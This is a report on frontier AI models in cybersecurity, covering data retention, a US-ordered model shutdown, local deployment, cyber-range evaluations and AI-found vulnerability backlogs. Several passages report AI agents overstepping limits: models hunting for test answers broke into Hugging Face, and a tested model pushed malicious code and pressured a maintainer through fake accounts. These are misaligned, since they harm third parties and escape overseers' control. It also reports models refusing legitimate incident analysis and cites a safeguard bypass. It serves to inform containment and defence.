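Some businesses reduce this risk by insisting on zero data retention. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers who connect their own software to its models that it will not keep their prompts or the answers after processing a request. Someone who breaks into OpenAI a month later should then find none of those prompts or answers.

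Deleting everything immediately also makes misuse harder to spot. An automatic filter can judge a single request, but some attacks only show up across many. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of a user who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also look like ordinary security work until someone looks at the requests together. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds the theft of business customers' credentials, which is hard to detect without watching for unusual behaviour.

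When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it therefore began keeping all the models' prompts and answers for 30 days. The rule applied even to customers with a zero-retention agreement and to those who used the models through a cloud company. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored text. If an automatic system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and a log that they can't alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

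This was still the default in November, when Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Eligible customers could temporarily use the Fable models without retention for internal work, but the exemption didn't mention Mythos, which vetted defenders use for the most dangerous tasks. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change by presenting the exemption as a reversal after businesses objected.

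The exemption is meant to last until customers can move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026. Under this scheme, the customer can store the records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software scans them for signs of serious misuse and sends any warnings to the customer's staff, so nobody at Anthropic has to read the text. Anthropic designed the scheme with more than 100 customers, many of which must follow strict rules about who may see legal advice, drug-safety reports or unpublished financial information.

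OpenAI's equivalent, Private Safety Processing, also looks for patterns across requests without showing the text to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The one exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which the law requires OpenAI to keep and report.

In April, VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* reported that OpenAI might limit its most permissive security models where it could not see how customers used them. OpenAI's restricted-access programme now requires projects with zero retention to set up Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

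Both systems reduce the number of people who can read a customer's data, and a provider can't lose or hand over records it doesn't hold. But the customer still has to trust software it can't inspect, running on machines it doesn't control. A government might also order a provider to start keeping records. Either system may well be enough for a bank with ordinary privacy worries, but both are less satisfactory for a foreign defence ministry whose main worry is the provider's own government.

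### How the US government switched off two models

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw a service its customers were already using. It did so after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past the safeguards on the Fable 5 model. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report within days of the model's release.

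The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks described the bypass as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic says the testers found only a few minor flaws that were already known.

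On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone, though its older models stayed available.

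Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all find them, and that every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but outsiders could check it, and the security professionals who protested against the order made much the same point. If this result is right, the order kept the models from defenders without denying attackers anything in the report.

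On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement, but only for Mythos 5, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. Anthropic could then restore that model to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The same day, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it would release its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

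The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often. It promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating to restore Mythos 5 to the other members of Project Glasswing, including those abroad.

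### Whether using a model counts as an export

The legal basis for the order was questionable. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department relied on two powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other applies when an item might reach the military intelligence services of particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners from every country.

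The department had also never treated remote use of a model as an export. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives neither the technology nor the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies the same reasoning to Fable, whose users send a prompt and get an answer but never see the weights. The same rules don't count giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program as an export, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. This weakens a reply the department might make, that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order overturned.

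The department would have a stronger case for controlling the weights. Rozenshtein considers them the clearest fit for export law, because they are the technology itself. If an American developer installed a closed model at a French bank, it would be sending the weights abroad, and the US government could more easily justify blocking that delivery than the bank's remote use of the model. A foreign customer that wants an American closed model on its own site may therefore still need the US government's consent.

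### How allies reacted

French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight, as Woodward and Rogoyski report. CEPA argues that the shutdown hurt cyber defenders, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. Customers who bought the models through a large cloud company lost access at the same time as everyone else, because the order applied to Anthropic, which supplied the models.

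The shutdown lasted 19 days for most users and affected only two models. Customers could switch to an older Claude model or one from OpenAI, but switching takes time if a company has built a particular model into its systems, and some businesses had to stop in the middle of a task. A customer can reduce this risk by testing a second developer's model in advance, which is far cheaper than buying its own hardware. But if that developer is also American, the same government can order it to shut down its model.

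Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny access to it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China responded by building or reviving their own satellite systems, together spending tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski think promises about AI will be even harder to believe, because the models belong to private companies with duties to their shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government.

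### National control over where models run

Few countries could respond by building their own frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the strongest models. A country starting with little AI capability would have to spend billions of dollars, and keep spending more each year to avoid falling behind.

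Woodward and Rogoyski think such a country should aim for inference sovereignty instead. Inference means running a trained model, so a country has inference sovereignty if it controls the machines on which its important organisations run their models. The models could be open-weight or under licence from a developer. The pair give rough costs:

| What the country gets | Indicative cost | Problem it addresses |
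|---|---|---|
| Domestic machines to run models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign government cuts off access |
| Legal control over the data, with the power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly for lawyers and institutions | Foreigners can see sensitive data |
| Open-weight models adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | The market neglects local needs |
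| People who can test, adapt and run the models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Nobody can judge a model or put it to use |

The requirement in the last row may be the hardest to meet. A government can buy machines within a year or two, but it has to compete with AI companies for the staff.

Inference sovereignty also leaves a country dependent on others for hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index from the think tank CNAS in which about 70% of national AI projects involve a foreign partner, usually an American one. CNAS concludes that building national data centres mostly moves a country's dependence from one part of the American technology industry to another. The country does still depend on that industry for future supplies, but a computer already in a government building is much harder to withdraw than an online service.

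Open-weight models carry a political risk too. In July 2026 Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese ones, so a country that planned to download them later might have been unable to. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend keeping lawful copies of the weights and the machines to run them. They agree with the startups' letter from the same month that a service operated remotely by a company in a hostile country poses a different risk from a copy of the company's weights running at home, where the company can neither see the data nor switch the model off.

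A country's own machines will usually run a weaker model than the best hosted one. Woodward and Rogoyski think the weaker model is good enough for sorting logs, writing detection rules, deciding which patches to install first and reviewing code. They describe it as a minimum for national defence, and still want allies to negotiate guaranteed access to the strongest models.

### Isolated networks, data rules and blocked requests

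Some organisations can't use a hosted model. Operators of power stations, weapons systems and classified networks may keep their most important machines off the internet, and connecting them to an AI service would remove that protection. A local model can work inside the isolated network, but staff have to bring in new versions by hand, so the model tends to fall further behind.

Other organisations have a connection but can't freely send their data over it. Laws and contracts may require the data to stay in one country or limit who can see them. Anthropic's business customers said that each time another company held their data, they had to notify their own customers and update contracts. Choosing a data centre in the right country solves only part of the problem, because a foreign company may still operate it.

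Hosted models can also refuse to help defenders who are responding to an attack. In July 2026, Hugging Face discovered an intruder by using AI to sort through security alerts, but commercial models then blocked its analysis of the attack. Its staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines instead, so the analysis did not send the attacker's data, or the stolen credentials mentioned in it, outside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable local model tested and ready before an attack. The programmer Simon Willison calls the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting defenders.

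Refusals like these are partly deliberate. Anthropic sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless so that dangerous ones are less likely to get through. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and the filter it added to end the June shutdown blocked even more requests. Vetted access reduces these refusals, but OpenAI warns that some safeguards can apply even at its highest access level, Daybreak Red.

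Vetted access can also end without notice. OpenAI's participant terms for Trusted Access for Cyber allow the company to suspend or end a customer's access at its sole discretion, without a refund. If someone uses the customer's access in breach of the terms and OpenAI has to pay a third party as a result, the customer must cover the cost. These terms are understandable for a company supplying dangerous tools, but they mean a hospital can't assume it will have access during an emergency.

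Hugging Face's experience may not transfer easily to that hospital. The company's business is hosting AI models, so it already had suitable machines and people who knew how to run them. In the comments on its report, one reader asked whether small organisations would be helpless without an expensive server. Another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four of Nvidia's small Spark computers and could do this kind of analysis. Even if so, somebody has to set up the computers beforehand and understand the results.

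### Four ways to keep more control

People use the term "private AI" loosely for several arrangements. An organisation can run an open-weight model on its own hardware, or license a closed model from a developer that agrees to install it on site. In a private cloud, a cloud company runs the model in an isolated environment reserved for one customer. Confidential computing uses processors that keep data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only inside a protected area that the machine's operator can't normally read. These processors can also produce a signed record of the software they are running, which a customer can check before sending any data.

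| | Open weights on own hardware | Closed weights licensed to the customer's site | Private cloud | Confidential computing in a cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could read the data | The organisation | The organisation, unless the software reports back to the developer | The cloud company, and the developer if the terms allow it | Only the approved software, if the protection holds |
| Who could stop the use | Nobody outside, once the organisation has the weights | The developer, if the licence expires or needs renewal | The cloud company, the developer or their governments | The cloud company or its government; also the developer of a closed model |
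| Capability | Behind the best closed models | Whatever the developer is willing to license | Often the same models as the public service | The best model available in this form |
| Cost | Hardware, electricity and specialist staff | The same, plus a licence | Fees for use or reserved machines | Similar to private cloud, with some extra work |
| Risk of stolen weights | None that matters, since anyone can download them | Highest, because a copy sits in the customer's building | Lower, because the copy stays in a professional data centre | Lowest of the cloud options, if the protection holds |

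Vendors already offer all four in some form. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are open-weight models that an organisation can download. Since 2025 Google has offered its Gemini models on hardware that can run in a customer's own data centre without an internet connection. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6-Cyber to approved defenders through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock. When customers use Fable or Mythos through Bedrock, the records that Anthropic requires stay with Amazon. Cloud companies also rent out machines whose Nvidia processors support confidential computing, and customers can run open-weight models on them.

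Organisations cannot run the strongest security models on their own premises. Anthropic offers Fable and Mythos only through its own services and those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A power company that insists on using its own hardware therefore has to accept a weaker model.

Developers have good reasons for this, since they can't recall stolen weights or monitor what a thief does with them. Hundreds of customers would each need to guard their copy as well as the developer guards the original. Confidential computing could help too, because it can hide the weights from the customer just as it hides the data from a cloud company. But researchers have broken such protections before, and an intelligence service that owned the machine could keep trying to break them for as long as it liked.

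Encryption keys held by the customer, as in the new schemes from Anthropic and OpenAI, give less protection than confidential computing because they secure only stored records. The model still has to process each request unencrypted. Neither method protects against a shutdown, and a customer that held all its own keys could still have lost access to Fable in June.

Owning the hardware makes most sense for an organisation that uses it constantly. Suppose a suitable server costs £300,000 and lasts three years. That is £100,000 a year before electricity and staff. The British government exercise that reviewed the code of nine organisations cost £13,000 in model fees, so £100,000 would pay for between seven and eight such exercises. The largest open-weight models need even more hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), which would fill 1.4 terabytes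 of memory even if each took only half a byte.

Most organisations would be better off using both hosted and local models than moving everything onto their own machines. A software company could send its already published code to a hosted model and keep a smaller local model for incident logs and lists of unrepaired flaws. The local model would also serve as a backup if the hosted one refused a request or became unavailable. A trailing-edge organisation probably can't maintain even a small local model, and would do better to arrange in advance for a security firm to bring a tested one when needed.

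### The organisation has to contain the model itself

OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on the models that broke into Hugging Face, and was testing them in an environment it believed was isolated. The models were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can turn software flaws into real attacks. According to Fortune, the models were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

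The models obtained credentials and used a previously unknown flaw on the way in. They then carried out many thousands of actions and spread to several groups of machines over a weekend. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials, but it found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones now reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. TechCentral.ie quotes OpenAI as saying it needed stronger protections during evaluations and better monitoring of internal tests.

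Woodward and Rogoyski think that describing the models as having gone rogue, as many news reports did, distracts from the human mistakes. People at OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test properly, and the models then looked for a way through computer systems, as their task required. The criticism is fair, but the incident also shows that an ordinary instruction to solve a problem can lead to a break-in if nothing stops the agent.

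A second case in July involved Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that specialises in testing AI. AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a system given an objective, but without an understanding of what its operator intends, will take any route that works, including ones the operator would have forbidden but never thought of. Nobody can list all those routes in advance, so an organisation needs technical barriers as well as written instructions.

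Besides the OpenAI and AISI incidents, Anthropic reported on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, and Woodward and Rogoyski note a similar announcement by Meta in August. All these organisations have far more AI expertise than a hospital or a water company. However, at least in the OpenAI and AISI incidents, the conditions were unusually dangerous because very capable models had fewer safeguards than usual. A weaker model that summarises log files is much less likely to break into other systems.

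An organisation that runs its own model can move towards those conditions unintentionally. It may choose an open-weight model because that model refuses fewer requests, then give it passwords and access to live systems to make it more useful. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi K3, warns that the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are unclear. It advises customers to state explicitly any limits an agent must stay within.

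If those limits fail, nobody outside the organisation will notice. The developer of a hosted model may see that an employee is misusing it or that someone has stolen an account, but an organisation running a local model has to watch for both itself. An intruder who takes over the machine running the model also gets a capable hacking assistant that is already inside the network.

The organisation can still do a lot to limit the danger. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that any organisation can practise containment on its own systems, with or without a frontier model. It can keep the agent's machine off the internet, give the agent only the permissions its current job needs, and store the record of its actions where the agent can't change it. Many jobs need very little access. To reconstruct an attack like the one on Hugging Face, for example, a model can read a copy of the logs on a separate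 machine after the organisation has cancelled the old passwords.

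## What controlled tests show about AI in attack and defence

In April 2026 Britain's AISI reported that an AI model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a weakly defended company network for the first time. By December, two newer models had broken into a much better defended network in every run they finished. Defence has no comparable series of results, partly because researchers have tested it less. The closest to a direct comparison is a 2025 contest in which the same model attacked and defended at the same time.

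### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI tests how well models can attack simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, without human help. The model plans the attack, links many steps together and tries something else when a step fails. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company network with weak defences, in which AISI planted a route for the attacker to find. The attack has 32 steps, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

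In March 2026 the NCSC reported that no public model could yet complete a realistic simulated intrusion into a company. The best one got more than halfway, completing nearly six times as many steps as the best model eighteen months earlier. Models did badly at tasks for which they had little training data, such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), and at managing several processes at once.

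Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones the following month. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the first version succeeded in three attempts out of ten and a later version in six. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved, in three attempts out of ten. By July the leading American models reached step 28.5 of 32 in The Last Ones on average. Since the best models finished in six or seven attempts out of ten, their failed attempts probably got about two-thirds of the way through.

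AISI responded by building harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, imitates the office network of an invented company that does commercially sensitive research. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route. A model therefore has to find a way through that the designers didn't intend.

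AISI tried three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, with their cyber safeguards switched off:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A fault in AISI's equipment cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news reports compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time needed to pass a test with the time needed to build it, which doesn't show how long human attackers would take.

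The jump from no solutions to a perfect record probably makes the improvement look more sudden than it was, because a model that gets nine-tenths of the way through the network scores the same as one that never starts. AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. But the two Astra models also worked in a way that AISI had not seen on its ranges before. They formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had expected the range to stay difficult for much longer, and has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year.

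### Nobody was defending Zero Energy

The range had automated security controls, but no security team to investigate an alert, cancel a password or disconnect a machine. A median run of 15 hours would have given a team plenty of time to act if it noticed the attack. In March the NCSC said that attacks by AI models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

Models have since become better at breaking in, but perhaps not at hiding. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on short exercises. Average success rose from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, and from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion, which covers avoiding detection. The exercises were separate, so an intruder who had to succeed at several evasion tasks in a row would have a much lower chance than 52% of staying hidden throughout.

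AISI also made a mistake in configuring Zero Energy, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They still had no login credentials, but AISI says they effectively began like an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. The results are therefore better evidence that the models can take over a network from inside than that they can break in from the internet. This slightly weakens AISI's conclusion that the test supports OpenAI's Critical rating, since one of OpenAI's criteria is a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, though it thought GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

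AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version, one outside the network and one with a foothold.

Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. An attacker has less to search, which makes the task easier, but no employees to trick, which makes it harder. If the twelve runs were independent, a perfect record would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74% on this network. Testing on only one network is a bigger limitation than the number of runs, because the results don't show how the model would do on a different one.

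AISI ran the test with the safeguards off, so it shows what GPT-6.2 Astra can do when it doesn't refuse requests. A criminal using the public version would first have to get past OpenAI's filters. AISI nevertheless calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing the range doesn't show how much more the model could have done.

### DARPA's test of automatic patching

The best-known test of AI for defence, DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, ended in August 2025 with seven teams in the final. Each had built a system to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source programs without human help. The organisers planted 70 flaws. According to DARPA, the systems found 54 of them and patched 43, which are the 77% and 61% quoted earlier. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, and patched 11 of those. The average cost was about $152 per task.

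These figures pool all the teams, so a flaw counted as found if any of the seven systems found it. An organisation using only one system should expect a lower rate, perhaps much lower. For example, seven systems that each independently found 20% of the flaws would together find 79% of them. The real systems' searches must have overlapped, so the better ones found more than 20%, but the pooled figure doesn't show how much more.

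A patch costs about the same as one of GPT-6.2 Astra's break-ins, but the two tasks are mostly not comparable. The systems in DARPA's contest worked on copies of programs while nobody attacked them, and no hospital had to install the patches. The models have also improved a great deal since then, as Mozilla's experience with Mythos Preview shows. The contest is good evidence that automatic patching was already practical in 2025, but it doesn't show whether defenders have kept up with attackers since.

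### The same model on both sides

Balassone and colleagues compared attack and defence more directly, using Battlegrounds, an online game run by the security training company Hack The Box. Two teams each receive a copy of the same vulnerable machine and have 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other team's.

Each team in the experiment ran two AI agents at the same time, one attacking and one defending. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025. The defending agent had full administrator access to its own machine, while the attacking agent began with only the other machine's network address. A team could earn 100 points for a file proving it had reached an ordinary user's account, another 200 for a file proving full control, and up to 200 for keeping its own services running.

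The researchers ran 23 matches on 20 different machines, which gave them 46 team results. The recorded model fees came to $194 in total.

In one match, the agent found a file server that let anyone in without a password, and downloaded a record of commands that somebody had typed on the machine. The record contained a database password, which the agent tried for remote login, and it worked. The agent then took full control by using a program that had more permissions than it needed.

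In another match, a defending agent noticed that outsiders could reach a debugging tool and use it to run their own commands. The agent backed up the script responsible, removed the debugging option and restarted the service. This fixed the vulnerability without taking anything offline, which was unusual.

The results depended heavily on what counted as a successful defence:

| Outcome | Teams, out of 46 | Rate (95% confidence interval) | p-value for the difference from the first row |
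|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker got into the other machine | 13 | 28.3% (17.3–42.5%) | – |
| The defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% (40.2–67.8%) | 0.019 |
| The defender patched a flaw and kept every service fully available | 11 | 23.9% (13.9–37.9%) | 0.81 |
| The defender did both, and no attacker got in | 7 | 15.2% (7.6–28.2%) | 0.21 |

The p-values come from Fisher's exact test. Each is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if attackers and defenders had the same underlying success rate. Balassone and colleagues decided in advance to treat p-values below 0.05 as significant.

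By the easiest standard, defenders did almost twice as well as attackers. But 14 of the 25 teams that patched a flaw also lost points because their services went down. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and broke something that had been working. The other 11 teams didn't lose points this way, but attackers still got into four of their systems, either before the patch or through another flaw.

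Of the 23 matches, 12 were draws. Downtime decided ten of the other 11, in which the two teams had equal attack points and the team whose services had stayed up longer won. This fits Chismon's argument that a botched defence can do as much damage as an attack, at least for the models of 2025.

Patching one flaw also gave surprisingly little protection. Attackers got into 8 of the 25 machines where the defender had patched at least one flaw, and 5 of the 21 where it had patched none. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance. Some machines probably also had flaws that were easy to find, which would have helped both the defender and the attacker. Even so, whether the defender patched at least one flaw is a poor measure of whether a machine is safe.

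### Near-parity or too few matches?

Balassone and colleagues conclude that AI did about equally well at attack and defence, and that no experiment has shown that AI inherently favours attackers. The second conclusion was reasonable in 2025. But their data don't establish that attack and defence were nearly equal, because a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be large.

By the strictest standard, attackers succeeded 13 percentage points more often than defenders. The confidence interval for this gap runs from 3.6 points in the defenders' favour to 29.7 points in the attackers' favour, so the experiment is compatible with no difference or with attackers succeeding far more often. The researchers had 46 results for each role and would have needed roughly 155 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 13 points. They couldn't play more matches because Hack The Box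 closed the game in June 2025.

The comparison also favours attackers, because a defender met the strictest standard only by patching a flaw, keeping everything running and never letting anyone in, whereas an attacker only had to get in. Many attackers got in but achieved little more. Six of the 46 teams captured a file from an ordinary user's account, and only one took full control of a machine. Defenders succeeded 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.0% for attackers if capturing the user's file counts as success. If only full control counts, defenders had seven successes and attackers had one. But the 15-minute limit probably stopped some attacks that would have succeeded with more time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on Zero Energy took more than 60 times as long as that limit.

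The statistical test treats all the results as independent, which they weren't. Two teams in a match shared the same type of machine, and one team's patch could prevent the other team's break-in. The paper calls this choice conservative, meaning that a paired analysis would make any difference clearer. That may be right, but if results on the same machine tend to be similar, 46 results contain less information than 46 independent trials would.

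Some failures had little to do with attack or defence. The attacking agents had trouble with a common tool for opening a remote connection. People had to suggest another method, and also had to redirect agents that had lost their way, so the contest wasn't fully autonomous. Because Hack The Box published no list of the flaws on each machine, the researchers sometimes couldn't tell whether an attack had failed because of a good defence or because the attacker had missed an obvious flaw.

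Two of the seven researchers, including the lead author, work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents, and the paper ends by urging defenders to adopt that software. That commercial interest is a reason to rely on the paper's figures more than on its recommendations. It doesn't make the measurements wrong, and the paper publishes the result of every match.

The paper also suggests that language models may be naturally better at defence, because they are good at recognising familiar patterns and less good at inventing new attacks. Its results offer some support, though the samples are small. Defending agents detected all four cases of SQL injection, a well-documented way of slipping commands into a database, and attackers exploited none of them. Attackers did better with flaws that let them run commands directly on the machine, and got in 8 times out of 16. But AISI's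 account of the Astra models doing original security research suggests that any lack of inventiveness was limited to the models of 2025.

### Why researchers test attack more often

An attack test is easier to score than a defence test because a computer can check whether the model reached the protected file. A defence test also needs an attacker, and a weak one makes any defence look good, so the result means little unless the researchers know how good the attacker is. The strictest standard in the Battlegrounds experiment had this problem, since defenders got credit when the attacker failed to find a flaw. A defence test must also check that legitimate users can still do their work. Balassone and colleagues found few evaluations that checked this during an attack, and several widely used benchmarks didn't measure defence at all.

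Governments and developers also want attack tests more than defence tests, because they need to know whether a model could help criminals so much that it is too dangerous to release. OpenAI's Critical rating depends on such tests. They don't face an equally urgent decision when a model is good at repairing networks. As a result, the public learns quickly when a model becomes a better attacker, but might not learn for months that it has also become a better defender.

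### A test that could compare the two sides

A fair test could start from a network like Zero Energy and give the same model to an attacker and a defender. Throughout the test, the defender could read logs, cancel passwords, install patches and disconnect machines while simulated employees tried to do their jobs. Both sides could spend the same amount on the model, and the defender would lose points for every hour a service was down.

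That would reveal who wins when both sides have AI, but not which side AI has helped more. For that, the researchers would also need matches in which one side or neither has the model, with people using ordinary security tools instead. The results might look like this, with invented figures for the chance of a successful break-in:

| | Defender without AI | Defender with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker without AI | 20% | 8% |
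| Attacker with AI | 50% | 15% |

Zero Energy covers only the lower left of this table, where only the attacker has AI, and it did not include even a human defender. In the table, giving AI to the attacker alone raises the chance of a break-in from 20% to 50%, but giving it to both sides lowers the chance to 15%. Someone who saw only the first result would conclude that AI was a disaster for defenders.

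Downtime could reverse that conclusion. Suppose a break-in costs the company £100,000 and an hour of downtime costs £1,000. Without AI on either side, the expected loss from break-ins is £20,000. With AI on both sides it falls to £15,000, but eight hours of downtime caused by the defending agent would raise the total to £23,000, which is more than the loss without AI. An agent that shuts down every suspicious machine would score very well in a test that ignored downtime.

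Equal budgets are hard to define because an attacker chooses when to strike and pays for the model only during the attack, whereas a defender has to watch all year. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack cost about $11 an hour. A defender who ran an equally busy agent nonstop for a year would spend roughly $96,000, nearly 570 times the cost of one attack. A sensible defender would instead have a cheaper model watch the logs and call in the expensive one when something looked wrong. The researchers could therefore run the test twice, first with equal spending during an attack and then with the yearly budget of a real organisation, such as a small hospital.

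Balassone and colleagues recommend recording how long each side takes as well as whether it succeeds. This would show, for example, whether defenders usually notice an intruder before the attacker reaches anything valuable. They also suggest gradually adding the delays that real organisations face, such as when a patch needs several rounds of approval or conflicts with other software. If defenders win when they can patch at once but lose when approval takes a day, the problem lies more with the organisation's procedures than with the model.

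## Whether fixes can keep pace with the flaws AI finds

AI has so far sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. By May 2026, six weeks into Project Glasswing, Anthropic thought checking, reporting and patching flaws had become the bottleneck.

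### What Project Glasswing has produced

Glasswing's members search their own software for flaws, while Anthropic searches open-source projects and reports what it finds to their maintainers. By late May the members had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. One member, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers did.

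The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives a later total of at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That total includes flaws of every severity, so it can't be compared directly with the 10,000. It also comes from a survey of only some members, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders can't check these totals. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and quietly patch in their own products don't appear in Anthropic's public records.

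The open-source work is easier to track because Anthropic publishes its counts. Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists, preserves some of the May figures. Anthropic (2026) reports later numbers for disclosure and patching, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the number of candidates confirmed as valid.

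| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models reported | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by a reviewer | 1,587 (only those the model rated serious) | 6,009 |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 1,596, in 281 projects | 5,087, in 680 projects |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Installed by users | Unknown | Unknown |

Some disclosed flaws are unconfirmed, because Anthropic sends unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them. The value in the last row is unknown because an open-source project usually can't tell who runs its software.

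Between the two dates, the models reported about 640 new candidates a week. Anthropic disclosed about 150 a week, and maintainers patched about 23. The number of disclosed flaws without a known patch therefore rose from 1,499 to 4,458.

In May, Anthropic said the number of patches was low partly because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. By November, all the May reports were more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws from those 1,596 reports, 967 would still have had no known patch. Some of the 967 were probably mistakes or duplicates, and Anthropic may miss fixes that projects release without an announcement. But the backlog would be small only if these explanations accounted for most of the 967.

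### Two counts of the fixes

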